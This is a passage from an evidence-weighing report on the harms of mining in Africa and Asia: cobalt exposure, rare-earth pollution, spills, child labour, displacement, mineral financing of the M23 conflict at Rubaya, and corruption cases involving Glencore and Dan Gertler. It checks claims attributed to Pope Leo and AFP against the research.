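This is good evidence of exposure but weaker evidence of illness. The researchers tested a small group once, in a neighbourhood with extreme conditions, and did not follow them to see who fell ill. Cobalt in urine mostly reflects what a person has taken in over the past few days. But the comparison group also lived in a mining city, so the gap between Kasulo and a place with no mining would probably be wider.

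*Metal mining and birth defects* (Van Brusselen and colleagues, 2020), published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, studied newborns in Lubumbashi, the largest city in Congo's copper belt. Between 2013 and 2015, the researchers compared 138 newborns who had visible birth defects with 108 healthy babies born in the same maternity wards. They asked the mothers about their lives and their partners' work, and measured metals in blood, urine, placentas and household dust.

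The father's job had the strongest link to birth defects, with the odds 5.5 times as high if he worked in mining. Few fathers did, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 25. The researchers recorded visible defects in only about one birth in a thousand, so even a fivefold increase would leave them rare.

The metal measurements did not explain the link. Babies with defects had no more cobalt or copper in their samples than healthy babies. They tended to have more manganese and perhaps more zinc, but no one mines either metal in Lubumbashi. Miners may bring home some other poison, or exposure may damage sperm before conception, which a test at birth would miss. The link may also be misleading, because the study included few fathers who were miners. The study justifies a larger one but does not prove that cobalt mining causes birth defects.

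People who live near the large industrial mines also report illness. RAID, a British group that investigates companies, and the Congolese group Afrewatch interviewed 144 people in 25 towns and villages for *Beneath the Green* (2024). More than half said pollution was harming the reproductive health of women and girls. Nobody examined the women, so the interviews cannot establish the cause, but complaints from so many places deserve a medical study.

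### Rare earths in China and Myanmar

The worst documented damage from rare earths is in Asia. China gets most of its heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, from soft clays in the south of the country, according to S&P Global. These clays are cheap to mine because the metals cling loosely to the surface of the grains. Workers drill holes into a hillside and pump in a solution of ammonium sulphate. The ammonium replaces the rare earths, which wash out into pools at the bottom of the hill. Workers then add another chemical to make the metals settle.

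This method avoids digging a large pit, but some of the solution escapes into streams and groundwater, and the soaked hillside may collapse. In 2012 a Chinese official put the cost of cleaning up one mining area, Ganzhou, at 38 billion yuan, then about $6 billion. The authorities closed many mines, and much of the work moved across the border to Myanmar, where armed groups control the land and hardly anyone enforces environmental rules.

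Global Witness, a campaign group, used satellite images to follow the move. In *Myanmar's Poisoned Mountains* (2022) it counted more than 2,700 collection pools at almost 300 sites, spread over an area about the size of Singapore. The images cannot show what is in the water. In 2025 Thai officials found unsafe levels of arsenic in the Kok River, which flows into Thailand from Myanmar. Suspected sources include rare-earth mines and gold mines upstream.

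Madagascar has the same kind of clay at Ampasindava. The developer, Harena, hopes to start production there in 2028 and plans to dig up the top 8 to 10 metres of clay, S&P Global reports. Harena's chief described such mines as "massive excavation projects". Treating the clay above ground should make the chemicals easier to contain, but Harena would have to strip the land to do it.

### Spills and collapses since 2025

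On 18 February 2025, a tailings dam failed at a copper plant near Chambishi in Zambia. The plant belongs to Sino-Metals Leach, a subsidiary of a Chinese state company. Acidic waste ran into a stream that feeds the Kafue, a river that more than half of Zambia's people depend on. Fish died at least 100 kilometres downstream, farmers lost crops, and the authorities shut off the water supply to Kitwe, a city of about 700,000.

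The size of the spill is disputed. The first official figure was 50 million litres, or roughly 50,000 tonnes. Drizit, a South African firm that Sino-Metals had hired to assess the damage, later estimated 1.5 million tonnes, thirty times as much. Sino-Metals ended Drizit's contract and rejects the estimate. The amount matters because metals that settle in a riverbed can keep entering fish and crops for years after the acid has washed away.

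Congo also had a spill that November, when waste water from a plant in Lubumbashi flooded nearby neighbourhoods. The government suspended operations at the site, which belongs to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huayou Cobalt.

Eleven days later, on 15 November, a makeshift bridge collapsed under a crowd of artisanal miners at Kalando, a copper and cobalt site in Lualaba province. Provincial officials counted at least 32 dead. The government agency that oversees artisanal mining reported that gunfire from soldiers guarding the site had caused a panic, so the disaster was partly a failure of policing. In January 2026, a landslide at the Rubaya coltan mines in the east of the country killed more than 200 people, according to the rebel authorities who control the area.

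Licensed industrial plants caused both spills, so putting artisanal miners out of business would not have protected the Kafue. Most of the people harmed by the spills lived downstream and had nothing to do with mining. The collapses killed artisanal miners, and stronger dams would not have saved the men at Kalando.

Most accidents in Congo's artisanal mines get far less attention, and the country has no reliable count of the deaths. Amnesty International reviewed news reports from Radio Okapi, a UN-run station, and found at least 80 deaths underground in southern Congo between September 2014 and December 2015. The station would not have reported every collapse, so the real number was probably higher.

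### How many children

Most articles about child labour in cobalt mining give a figure of 40,000 children. *This Is What We Die For* (2016), by Amnesty and Afrewatch, made the figure famous, but it came from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. UNICEF estimated that 40,000 children worked in mines of every kind across southern Congo in 2014. Many later writers have treated this estimate as a count of children mining cobalt. Amnesty's researchers interviewed 17 children, who described working up to twelve hours a day for a dollar or two.

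Researchers who did their own counts have generally found fewer children working in mining. In 2017 Benjamin Faber, Benjamin Krause and Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra, then at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed households in 150 mining communities in the copper belt and estimated that fewer than 5,000 children worked in mining. Two years later, staff from the German geological survey visited 58 artisanal copper and cobalt sites and saw children at 17. A project of the International Labour Organization has since registered more than 5,000 children by name, which suggests that the Berkeley estimate was too low or that the number has grown.

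A University of Nottingham survey suggests a total somewhere in between. *Blood Batteries* (2025) classed about 9% of the 1,431 artisanal cobalt miners surveyed as child labourers. Amnesty put the number of artisanal miners in the region at between 110,000 and 150,000. If 9% are children, that makes roughly 10,000 to 13,500. This estimate is rough because the miners who agreed to talk may not be typical and the workforce figure is old.

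The figures differ partly because researchers counted different things. A girl who washes ore in a river after school is a child labourer by most definitions, but an inspector looking for children in tunnels would not count her. Each method also misses some children. Parents may not admit to an interviewer that a son does illegal work, and household surveys leave out boys who live at the mine without their families. Site managers can send children away before visitors arrive. The number of children working also rises with the price of cobalt and during school holidays.

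The evidence supports a figure of at least several thousand children and doesn't rule out tens of thousands. This supports Leo's point in *Magnifica Humanitas* about children who crush ore, but the evidence is about copper and cobalt, not rare earths.

### Losing a home

Mining also takes land. Once the state has licensed a company to mine under a house, the family living there has little power to refuse. Amnesty and a Congolese partner interviewed more than 130 people around Kolwezi for *Powering Change or Business as Usual?* (2023). They found that companies expanding copper and cobalt mines had forced people out of their homes and fields, often with too little money to buy anything comparable.

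Catholic groups in Angola have gathered similar accounts. Catholic News Service's *In Angola, Catholic Church steps in to give a voice to mining-affected* reports that about 130 families in the southern province of Huíla lost their homes and land to a mining project. The bishops' justice and peace commission hired a lawyer, and a judge ordered the company to build new houses. The families got this remedy because the commission had the money and standing to take their case to court, which most villagers cannot do alone.

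In Angola's northeastern diamond provinces, people told the commission that mine waste had polluted a river they relied on for drinking, cooking and washing. Residents of another village, Mussolobela, said their houses shook as heavy machinery came closer. Father Celestino Epalanga, a Jesuit who works for the commission, said that Angola had exported diamonds for more than a hundred years and that the mining areas had gained no hospitals or schools from the trade.

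Epalanga also went to Cafunfo, a diamond town where security forces shot at protesters in January 2021. Catholic News Service says more than 30 people died. The police admitted to six deaths and called the protest a rebellion.

These accounts come from people who are campaigning against the companies, and the article does not include the companies' replies. The commission's lawyer, Consolação Miguel, said it was trying to get risk assessments and environmental reports that might link recent illnesses to mining. Of the possibility that contamination was killing people, she said, "We don't have sources to prove that -- but we all know." She may be right, but a company's lawyer could easily rebut that argument in court. The mining companies and the government control most of the information she needs.

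None of this testimony concerns rare earths, and diamonds are the only mineral the article links to a particular mine. The testimony supports what Leo said in Luanda about extractivism.

### Richer and sicker

Mining can also make people nearby better off. The best evidence across many countries is *Mines* (2019), in which Jan von der Goltz and Prabhat Barnwal matched household surveys to about 800 mines in 44 developing countries. They compared people living within five kilometres of a mine with people living a little farther from the same mine. Both groups share much the same climate, government and local economy, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the mine.

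Families close to a mine owned more but had worse health. They scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of possessions such as radios, bicycles and solid floors, enough to move an average household from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Anaemia was ten percentage points more common among women, and stunting was five points more common among young children. Lead can cause both conditions, and von der Goltz and Barnwal found the harm only near the types of mine where they expected heavy metal pollution.

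Pollution is the most likely explanation for the harm, but it is unproven because the researchers did not measure metals in anyone's blood. Some of the extra wealth may belong to people who moved in for work and were never poor. The surveys shift each village's recorded location by up to a few kilometres to protect privacy, so some households end up in the wrong group. This probably makes both the gains and the harm look smaller than they are.

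Other research has found some health benefits from mines. *Local Industrial Shocks and Infant Mortality* (2019), Anja Benshaul-Tolonen's study of gold mines in nine African countries, found that infant deaths fell by about half in places where large mines opened. Fewer infant deaths are compatible with more stunting. A mine may bring wages, a clinic and a road to the hospital, which help a baby survive diarrhoea or malaria but do much less to protect the same child from years of small doses of lead.

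The gains and losses may also go to different people, as two studies by Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud suggest. In a 2013 study of Peru, they found that incomes rose around the Yanacocha gold mine when it bought more from local businesses, even for people who did not work at the mine. In a 2016 study of Ghana, they found that the productivity of farms near gold mines fell by almost 40% relative to farms elsewhere over about eight years, probably because of pollution.

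The shopkeeper's gain also depends on the mine spending money locally. Father Gabriel Cambala, who works in northern Angola, told Catholic News Service that people there had once hoped the companies would build hospitals and schools, but had gained "almost not at all". Diamond mines can fly in their managers and much of their equipment, and diamonds are small and easy to ship out. An average across 44 countries includes both places like this and places where mining has paid for new houses.

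In Kasulo, a family could earn money by selling the ore from under its house while its children swallowed the dust. Such families at least had some income from the mining and some say in whether to dig, while the farmers along the Kafue who lost their crops had neither.

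## Whether minerals feed armed conflict

During the tour, Leo made one claim about how armed groups pay for wars and another about why wars happen. In Bamenda he said that people who plunder the land spend much of the profit on weapons. In Malabo he said that the exploitation of oil and minerals often drives armed conflict. There is good evidence that minerals help fund and spread wars in Africa, but much weaker evidence that they start wars.

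Bamenda is a poor example of either claim, because the conflict there is mainly about language and government. English speakers' resentment goes back to at least 1972, when Cameroon abolished a federal system that had given their regions some self-government. Security forces cracked down on protests by lawyers and teachers in 2016, and separatists took up arms the next year. The separatists complain that the government takes the money from oil off their coast, but they have raised funds mostly from supporters abroad and from kidnapping people for ransom.

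### How ore can lead to violence

Minerals can finance a group that is already fighting. The group does not need to know how to mine, because it can tax the diggers or put a roadblock on the only road out. Whatever the group is fighting for, the money buys weapons and food.

People can also fight for control of the minerals themselves. When the price of a metal doubles, the land containing it becomes more valuable, so rebels, soldiers and neighbouring states have a stronger reason to fight for it. A third possibility is that mining creates grievances. If a company takes farmland or hires outsiders, people may riot and the police may shoot at them. This violence may not involve any armed group.

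High mineral prices can also reduce violence, because miners who earn more have less reason to join a militia. It is therefore unclear from theory whether higher prices lead to more fighting.

### Violence when prices rise

In *This Mine is Mine!*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) tested whether minerals feed armed conflict in Africa. They divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres wide. For each square and year from 1997 to 2010, they recorded whether a large mine was operating and whether any political violence took place, from a protest to a battle.

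Squares with mines were more violent, but that could be because mines tend to be in places with other problems. The researchers therefore looked at how violence in each mining square changed as the world price of its main mineral rose and fell. A riot in one district of Guinea hardly affects the world price of aluminium ore, so if violence follows the price, the price is probably the cause. They also allowed for anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a coup or an election.

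When a mineral's price slightly more than doubled, the chance of violence in a mining square in a given year rose from 16.9% to 22.5%.

The paper is best known for the finding that rising mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the violence in African countries. That figure is an average across countries with mines, so Mauritania, which had very few violent events, counts as much as Congo. Across all violent events on the continent, Berman and colleagues found that rising prices explained between 3.5% and 7.7%. The effect was relatively small in Angola and Congo, where much of the violence took place.

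Prices also had less effect on battles than on riots, protests and attacks on civilians. In one of the two main versions of the analysis, the effect on battles was close to zero. Some of the violence that mining causes may therefore be more like a strike that turns deadly than a war.

There is also evidence that mines help finance rebel groups' fighting. A group that won a battle in a mining area was more likely to start fighting elsewhere the following year, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away. Each such victory was followed by an estimated 13 or so extra violent events, while the average group was involved in fewer than four a year. Battles in mining areas that didn't change who held the territory had only about a fifth of the effect, which suggests that control of the mine mattered, not just the group's strength. But the estimate is rough and rests on only 54 victories.

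The link between prices and violence was concentrated around foreign-owned mines, particularly those whose owners did not come from the former colonial power. In Congo, such owners would include Canadian and Chinese companies but not Belgian ones. Berman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The national army may protect companies with colonial ties better, or companies without them may be more willing to pay off rebels. As an example of such payments, they cite a report in which Global Witness accused a Chinese gold company of giving cash, food and rifles to militias in eastern Congo.

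Foreign members of ICMM, the industry council that publishes the Mining Principles, saw less conflict where they worked when mineral prices rose. This is weak evidence that the principles reduce conflict, because those areas were already calmer before the council existed.

In a 2019 study of commercial mines in Africa, the political scientist Darin Christensen found that protests and riots became about twice as likely after a mine opened, but rebel activity did not increase. Berman and colleagues also found more unrest around industrial mines, but they and Christensen disagree about whether those mines bring war. Christensen looked mainly at what happens when a company starts mining, while Berman and colleagues looked at what happens when an existing mine becomes more valuable.

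Neither study covers the mines of eastern Congo well, because most of them are small and dug by hand. A study by Jean-François Maystadt and colleagues covered only Congo, using data on mining concessions between 1997 and 2007. More valuable concessions had no effect on the number of violent events in their immediate territory but increased violence in the wider district. An armed group that earns money from a mine has a reason to keep the area around it peaceful and fight elsewhere.

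The type of mineral also matters. Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied how armed groups in eastern Congo responded to rising prices. When coltan prices rose around 2000, the groups took over coltan sites and taxed the output, because sacks of heavy ore are hard to hide. When gold prices rose, they were more likely to tax the villages where miners spent their money, because a miner can carry gold out in his pocket.

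### The coltan of Rubaya

The clearest current example of minerals financing armed conflict is Rubaya, a mining town in North Kivu province. It accounts for about 15% of the world's coltan, according to *Amnesty alleges killings and torture at M23-controlled mines in eastern DR Congo* (Boechat, 2026). The March 23 Movement (M23), a rebel group led by Congolese Tutsi, captured the area in April 2024. UN investigators say Rwanda arms M23 and fights beside it, which Rwanda has denied.

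M23 set up what amounts to a mining ministry. It issued permits to diggers and traders, and it doubled diggers' wages to keep them working, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Rebels plan to occupy mineral rich Congo region, UN experts warn* (2025). It also controlled the trade in about 120 tonnes of coltan a month.

Estimates of the rebels' income rose quickly. In September 2024 the head of the UN mission in Congo said a tax on production brought in about $300,000 a month (Reuters' *UN says Congo rebels generating $300 000 monthly in seized mining area* (2024)). A few months later, the UN's Group of Experts, which monitors sanctions on Congo, estimated that taxes on production and trade together brought in at least $800,000 a month (Creamer Media's *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025)). The difference may come as much from what each estimate covers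 as from any growth in the trade.

M23's $800,000 a month from 120 tonnes of coltan works out to a tax of nearly $7 a kilogram. Ore with a typical tantalum content was worth very roughly $50 a kilogram on the world market at the time, so M23 took perhaps an eighth of the value. Diggers, traders, exporters and transporters shared the rest. Leo's remark in Bamenda is plausible for the part that went to M23, though nobody outside the group has seen its accounts. It is less plausible for the trade as a whole, because most of the people who profit from smuggled coltan run businesses rather than armed groups.

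M23 controls the roads on the short smuggling route from Rubaya to Rwanda, where the Congolese ore is mixed with Rwanda's own and buyers can hardly tell them apart. The Group of Experts found that at least 150 tonnes crossed this way in 2024 and called it the region's largest recorded contamination of mineral supply chains, according to Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025). The true amount was probably much higher, since 150 tonnes is little more than a month's trade at Rubaya.

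The ore goes to smelters and then to capacitor makers, whose parts end up in phones, cars and computers. A year-long Global Witness investigation, published in June 2026, linked thousands of tonnes of Rubaya coltan to the supply chains of large technology and car companies (allAfrica's *Des multinationales liées au coltan de contrebande de Rubaya sous l'AFC-M23* (2026)). Some of it may be in data centres, but no one has worked out how much.

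Rwanda denies profiting from Congolese minerals. In 2025, ministers from the region decided to set up a commission of inquiry into the smuggling of these minerals despite Rwanda's opposition, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025).

After the landslide at Rubaya in January 2026, a second disaster there in March killed at least 200 more people, Boechat reports. In September Amnesty International accused M23 of torture, forced labour and killings at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold mine in South Kivu. Amnesty interviewed 26 people and documented the deaths of 18 artisanal miners. M23 fighters or guards allegedly beat ten of them to death. Amnesty also said that M23 and Rwanda's plunder of gold and coltan might amount to the war crime of pillage (allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026)).

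### Where the cobalt is

In its report on the Yaoundé speech, AFP blamed thirty years of violence in eastern Congo on competition for cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan. Of these, only coltan comes mainly from the war zone. Congo's cobalt and copper come from a belt around Kolwezi and Lubumbashi in the south-east, and Kolwezi is about 1,000 kilometres from Rubaya. The main lithium deposit, at Manono, is also well south of the fighting. AFP left out gold, tin and tungsten, which armed groups in the east tax and smuggle.

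The mistake makes the link with AI look stronger than it is. M23 doesn't control the cobalt mines, but a reader who is told that data centres use cobalt, and that cobalt funds a war, will conclude that AI pays for the war.

The cobalt belt does have some connection with the conflict. Taxes on copper and cobalt are a large part of the Congolese government's income, so they help pay for its army. The belt also had its own war when the province of Katanga tried to secede in 1960, and a Belgian mining company supported the secession with its tax payments.

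### Peace agreements and more fighting

The United States has tried to end the war partly by offering Congo and Rwanda a legal trade in minerals. The two countries signed a peace agreement in Washington on 27 June 2025, promising to respect each other's territory and stop supporting armed groups. Congo was to disarm the FDLR, a Hutu militia linked to the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and Rwanda was to withdraw its forces. In July, Congo and M23 agreed on principles for a ceasefire in separate talks in Doha, Qatar.

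In November 2025 the two governments initialled a further document, on economic cooperation, which covers responsible trade in minerals. It takes effect only if they carry out the military promises, and this has been the main obstacle. Most FDLR fighters were in areas held by M23 and Rwandan troops, where the Congolese army could not reach them, and some Congolese officers privately assured the militia that they would keep working with it.

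The presidents of Congo and Rwanda confirmed the deal in Washington in December 2025, and Congo signed an agreement giving American companies better access to its minerals. Within a week M23 captured Uvira, a city on Lake Tanganyika, though it withdrew the following month under American pressure. In *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo*, Mcmakin (2026) reports that by July the Group of Experts had found all sides breaking the terms and committing abuses.

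M23 had meanwhile grown to about 30,000 troops, and Rwanda had 14,000 to 18,000 in the area, according to Stratfor's *M23 Amasses 30,000 Troops in the East, Consolidates Parallel Administration* (2026), which cites UN findings reported by Bloomberg. Eighteen months earlier, the UN had estimated at least 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers there.

Outside pressure on the mineral trade also increased. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned Rwanda's main gold refinery. The next month President Félix Tshisekedi of Congo used his country's presidency of the UN Security Council to press for binding international rules against conflict minerals (Africa Confidential's *From UN pulpit, Tshisekedi calls for crackdown on conflict minerals trade* (2026)).

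Congo and M23 met again in Switzerland from 17 to 21 August. They agreed on a timetable for negotiations and a way to monitor ceasefire violations, but still disagreed about sanctions, detainees and political reforms, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Roadmap* (2026). On 30 October, local sources reported new fighting in the hills near Walikale, a town in a tin-rich part of North Kivu. Diarra notes in *Fighting Reported Near Walikale in Congo* (2026) that neither the army nor the UN had confirmed it.

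### Cause or finance

Many specialists on Congo object that minerals only finance this war, and politics, land and neighbouring states cause it. Communities in Masisi, the territory that includes Rubaya, were killing one another over land and local power in 1993, well before the coltan boom. The genocide in Rwanda the next year drove more than a million Hutu refugees into eastern Congo, along with many of the killers. Rwanda invaded in 1996 to break up the refugee camps and has intervened repeatedly since. M23 relaunched its rebellion in 2021, saying it wanted to protect Congolese Tutsi and fight the FDLR, according to Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025).

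Zobel Behalal of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group in Geneva, gives minerals a larger role. In *Violence for Sale* (2026), he argues that economic considerations, including access to valuable minerals and control of trade routes, appear to drive M23's advances. He finds similar motives on the government's side. Ugandan troops, who are in Congo as its allies, have secured roads used for smuggling gold, and some have allegedly taken part in the smuggling. Congo has also hired private military companies, including one run by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. Behalal thinks all these groups now have a reason to keep the war going.

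To separate cause from finance, a researcher would look for things that should differ between them.

| Evidence | If minerals caused the war | If they only financed it | In eastern Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fighting starts after a discovery or a jump in prices. | Fighting starts for other reasons, and mines fall later. | M23 returned in 2021 and took Rubaya in 2024. |
| Targets | Troops go where the ore is. | Troops also go after rivals, cities and land. | Troops do both. |
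| Conduct | The group digs, taxes and sells. | It also builds a state and changes who owns the land. | M23 does both. |
| Peace terms | The parties argue about ore. | They argue about power and security. | They argue mostly about power and security. |

M23's targets are mixed evidence on whether it fights for minerals. The UN Group of Experts found that in 2025 M23 seized a large gold mine at Twangiza and gained control of nearly half of South Kivu's tin ore and coltan. But M23 spent months attacking the FDLR in farming areas. It replaced traditional chiefs, destroyed land titles and brought in people it described as returning refugees, none of which is necessary for selling coltan. Its leaders want an autonomous region in the east.

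The peace terms are also ambiguous, because the talks between Congo and Rwanda treat minerals separately. A government that wanted Congolese ore would be unlikely to admit it during negotiations. The UN experts concluded that Rwanda aimed to control Congolese territory and natural resources, according to infonews.ca's *UN experts say Rwanda supported rebels in Congo and smuggled minerals*. Rwanda says the experts misrepresented its security concerns. Security and minerals could both be real motives, and a researcher would need internal Rwandan records to know which mattered more.

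Coltan alone probably could not sustain the war. Estimated tax revenue from Rubaya is $9.6 million a year, or less than a dollar a day for each of M23's 30,000 troops. The revenue amounted to more per soldier in 2024, when M23 was much smaller, and the group has since gained other mines and cities to tax. But its military advantage depends on drones, jamming equipment and air defences, which Rwanda's army supplies and mostly operates.

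Still, $800,000 a month matters in this war. The Congolese government was paying $300,000 a month through the governor of North Kivu to the militias that did much of its fighting. Money that prolongs a war can cause many deaths even if it didn't help start it. Leo's claim in Bamenda therefore holds up better for eastern Congo than his broader claim in Malabo.

In its first rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, M23 captured the city of Goma without trying to control mines, as some seventy researchers and activists pointed out in an open letter in 2014. The rebellion collapsed after donors cut aid to Rwanda and UN troops joined an offensive by the Congolese army. Pressure on Rwanda might work again, but M23 now has its own income from the mines and towns it holds, so its funding would be harder to cut off.

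## Corruption in African mining and the part of foreign interests

The Africa Progress Panel, a group led by the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, estimated in its 2013 report *Equity in Extractives* that Congo's government lost $1.36 billion on five sales of mining assets between 2010 and 2012. That was almost twice what the country spent on health and education in a year, and about 140 times the estimated $9.6 million that M23 collects each year in taxes at Rubaya.

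AFP had good reason to call African mining riddled with graft, although the pope did not mention mining when he spoke in Yaoundé about corruption. AFP's claim that foreign powers, above all China, take the wealth is harder to support. Courts and prosecutors have repeatedly found that foreign companies bribed African officials, but few of those companies were Chinese.

### Where the money goes missing

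A country can lose money on a mineral deposit before mining starts. If the government awards the rights without an auction, the official who picks the winner can demand a large bribe. In 2008 Guinea gave rights to half of Simandou, one of the world's richest iron-ore deposits, to a company linked to the Israeli businessman Beny Steinmetz. The company spent about $160 million on exploration, and in 2010 it agreed to sell 51% of its Guinean business to Vale for $2.5 billion. In January 2021 a Geneva court convicted Steinmetz of paying about $8.5 million in bribes to a wife of Guinea's late president. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2023 but shortened his prison sentence. Steinmetz denies wrongdoing.

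A state can also lose money on mines it partly owns when a state company sells its share cheaply to a favoured buyer, who can resell it at full price and pass some of the gain to the officials who approved the sale. In the five Congolese sales, the buyers paid about a sixth of what the Africa Progress Panel thought the assets were worth. Minority shares in mines are hard to value because their owners can't control the business and the price of copper may fall, but this would rarely explain such a large discount.

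Once a mine is working, its owner can move profit abroad by trading between companies it owns, which accountants call transfer pricing. In a hypothetical example, a mine spends $60 million a year to produce copper worth $100 million, in a country that taxes profit at 30%. The owner also has a trading company in a place that taxes profit at 5%.

| Millions of dollars a year (invented) | The mine sells at the market price | The mine sells to the trading company for $80 million | The trading company also charges the mine $10 million in fees |
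|---|---|---|---|
| Mine's profit | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Tax in the mining country | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Trading company's profit | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Tax on the trading company | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Owner's profit after both taxes | 28 | 33 | 35.5 |

The same copper reaches the same customers in all three cases, but in the last one the mining country collects only a quarter of the tax. This doesn't require bribing an official, and some of it is legal, because a trading company that ships and insures copper has earned a fee. The tax office has to prove that the fee is too high. In 2020 Zambia's Supreme Court ruled that Mopani Copper Mines, which Glencore then controlled, had sold copper to Glencore too cheaply between 2006 and 2009, and upheld a tax bill of about $13 million. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that governments in sub-Saharan Africa lose between $470 million and $730 million a year to profit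 shifting by mining companies.

Smugglers avoid tax more simply, by not declaring the metal at all. *On the Trail of African Gold* (2024), by the Swiss charity SWISSAID, estimates that 435 tonnes of gold worth more than $30 billion left Africa undeclared in 2022. Most of it went to the United Arab Emirates. Smuggled gold is easy to sell once a refinery has melted it, because nobody can then tell where it came from. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned Kigali's Gasabo refinery, its chairman, its managing director and three Rwandan mining companies, accusing them of helping to traffic Congolese minerals for M23's benefit, according to Radio Okapi's *Trafic illicite de minerais de l'Est de la RDC* (2026). Rwanda called the allegations politically motivated, according to *US Sanctions Target Rwandan Firms Over Congo Minerals* (2026). The US Treasury can impose sanctions without proving its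 case in court, so they are weaker evidence than a conviction.

Companies can also bribe inspectors, auditors or judges to leave them alone. The bribes may be small compared with a mine's income, and they can save the company a much larger tax bill or fine.

### What Glencore admitted

The Swiss mining and commodity trading company Glencore pleaded guilty on 24 May 2022 to conspiring to break the American law against bribing foreign officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Glencore Entered Guilty Pleas to Foreign Bribery and Market Manipulation Schemes*, the company paid intermediaries more than $100 million over more than a decade, intending much of it for officials in seven countries, five of them African. Glencore agreed to pay a $428.5 million fine and forfeit another $272.2 million.

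About $27.5 million of the payments concerned Congo. Glencore paid to avoid government audits and to get rid of a lawsuit, and its Congolese businesses gained at least $43 million, according to US prosecutors' figures cited by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Crusader Health, which provided health care in 11 African countries, had filed the lawsuit and said Glencore drove it out of business by bribing a public official to have the case thrown out. Van Voris reports in *Glencore ordered to pay $700 million by US judge in bribery case* that the judge awarded Crusader's founders $29.6 million.

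IPIS (2022), a Belgian research institute, noted that the Congolese part of Glencore's plea covered only small cases and not how the company had acquired its mines.

The plea also covered oil-related bribes in Cameroon. Glencore's British subsidiary admitted the details in a separate case in London. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Fraser* (Fraser, 2022), the company paid €10.5 million in bribes to officials of Cameroon's national oil company and national refinery between March 2012 and March 2015. In return, Glencore got favourable treatment when it bought and sold oil.

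The money reached Cameroon in two ways. Glencore paid about €4.2 million to an agent as false "service fees", which was then withdrawn in cash in Nigeria and taken to Cameroon, often by private jet. The other €6.3 million came from the company's own cash desk in Baar, Switzerland, mostly labelled as office expenses. The stated purpose of the first withdrawal, of €225,000, was "light crude oil – Cameroon entertainment". Similar withdrawals followed almost every month until February 2015. Fraser concluded that many people at Glencore must have been complicit.

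Fraser and the lawyers put the harm from the Cameroonian bribes at £22.8 million, between two and three times the amount of the bribes. Courts normally base this figure on the company's gross profit. The fine for the Cameroonian bribes was £56.9 million, after a one-third reduction for pleading guilty. For all seven charges, Glencore had to pay £182.9 million in fines and give up £93.5 million. None of it was compensation for the African countries, because Fraser agreed with prosecutors that the countries' losses were too hard to calculate in a criminal court, but victims could still sue.

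The case shows that foreign money has corrupted officials in Cameroon. But Fraser said all the offences related to crude oil trading, so the case can't support AFP's claim about mining.

### Dan Gertler's deals in Congo

The Israeli businessman Dan Gertler is central to the question of how foreign companies got their mines in Congo. He is a close friend of Joseph Kabila, the country's president from 2001 to 2019. The US Treasury sanctioned Gertler in December 2017, accusing him of making his fortune from "opaque and corrupt mining and oil deals". Gertler has consistently denied wrongdoing (Billionaires.Africa, 2026).

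In 2016, the New York hedge fund Och-Ziff paid $412 million to settle American criminal and civil claims about bribery in several African countries. Prosecutors said in court papers that the fund's partner in Congo had paid officials more than $100 million over about ten years for access to mines at favourable prices. They didn't name the partner, but their description matched Gertler.

The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland investigated the 2011 sale of state-owned shares in two Congolese mining companies. Its *Office of the Attorney General closes its criminal investigation against Glencore* (2024) says that a business partner of Glencore, whom it does not name, bribed a Congolese official and bought the shares for less than their value. The office held Glencore responsible for failing to prevent the bribery, fined the company 2 million Swiss francs and made it pay another $150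 million. Glencore's *Swiss and Dutch investigations resolved* (2024) emphasises that the offence was an organisational failure and that a business partner paid the bribe.

The Netherlands then dropped its own case against Glencore but went on investigating Fleurette, the holding company for Gertler's group. On 6 March 2026 prosecutors fined Fleurette €25.8 million for bribing Congolese officials to get mining licences (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, 2026). Dutch prosecutors can impose such a penalty without a trial, and it establishes guilt if the company accepts it, as Fleurette did. The New Arab reports that investigators suspected that tens of millions of dollars had gone to a top adviser to Kabila.

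Another well-known accusation concerns the Katanga mine in Congo. According to *When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, Glencore lent one of Gertler's companies $45 million in 2009 on condition that talks with Congo about the mine succeeded. The fee Congo wanted for signing the contract then fell from $585 million to $140 million. Swiss prosecutors looked into the renegotiation and dropped that part of the case. Their decision doesn't prove the deal was honest, but the allegation that the $445 million reduction was corrupt remains unproven.

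In January 2021, days before Donald Trump left office, the US Treasury gave Gertler a licence that in effect suspended the sanctions on him (Mining Journal's *Trump lifts Gertler's US ban in 11th hour reprieve*). The Biden administration revoked the licence within months. The Treasury later sanctioned a Congolese man, Alain Mukonda, and 12 companies linked to him. According to MyJoyOnline, the Treasury alleged that he had made 16 cash deposits, worth between $11 million and $13.5 million, into accounts of companies that ultimately belonged to Gertler's family.

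Gertler was still under sanctions in June 2026, when Jim Wormington of Human Rights Watch warned that Washington might ease them. Wormington wrote in allAfrica's *U.S. Investments in DR Congo Should Address Corruption, Rights* (2026) that Gertler was still receiving royalties from two mines owned by Glencore. In September the Treasury took a Congolese general off its sanctions list. OFAC's *Democratic Republic of the Congo-related Designations Removals* (2026) did not include Gertler, but it covered only a Congo-specific sanctions programme, and the Treasury had listed him under the Global Magnitsky Act.

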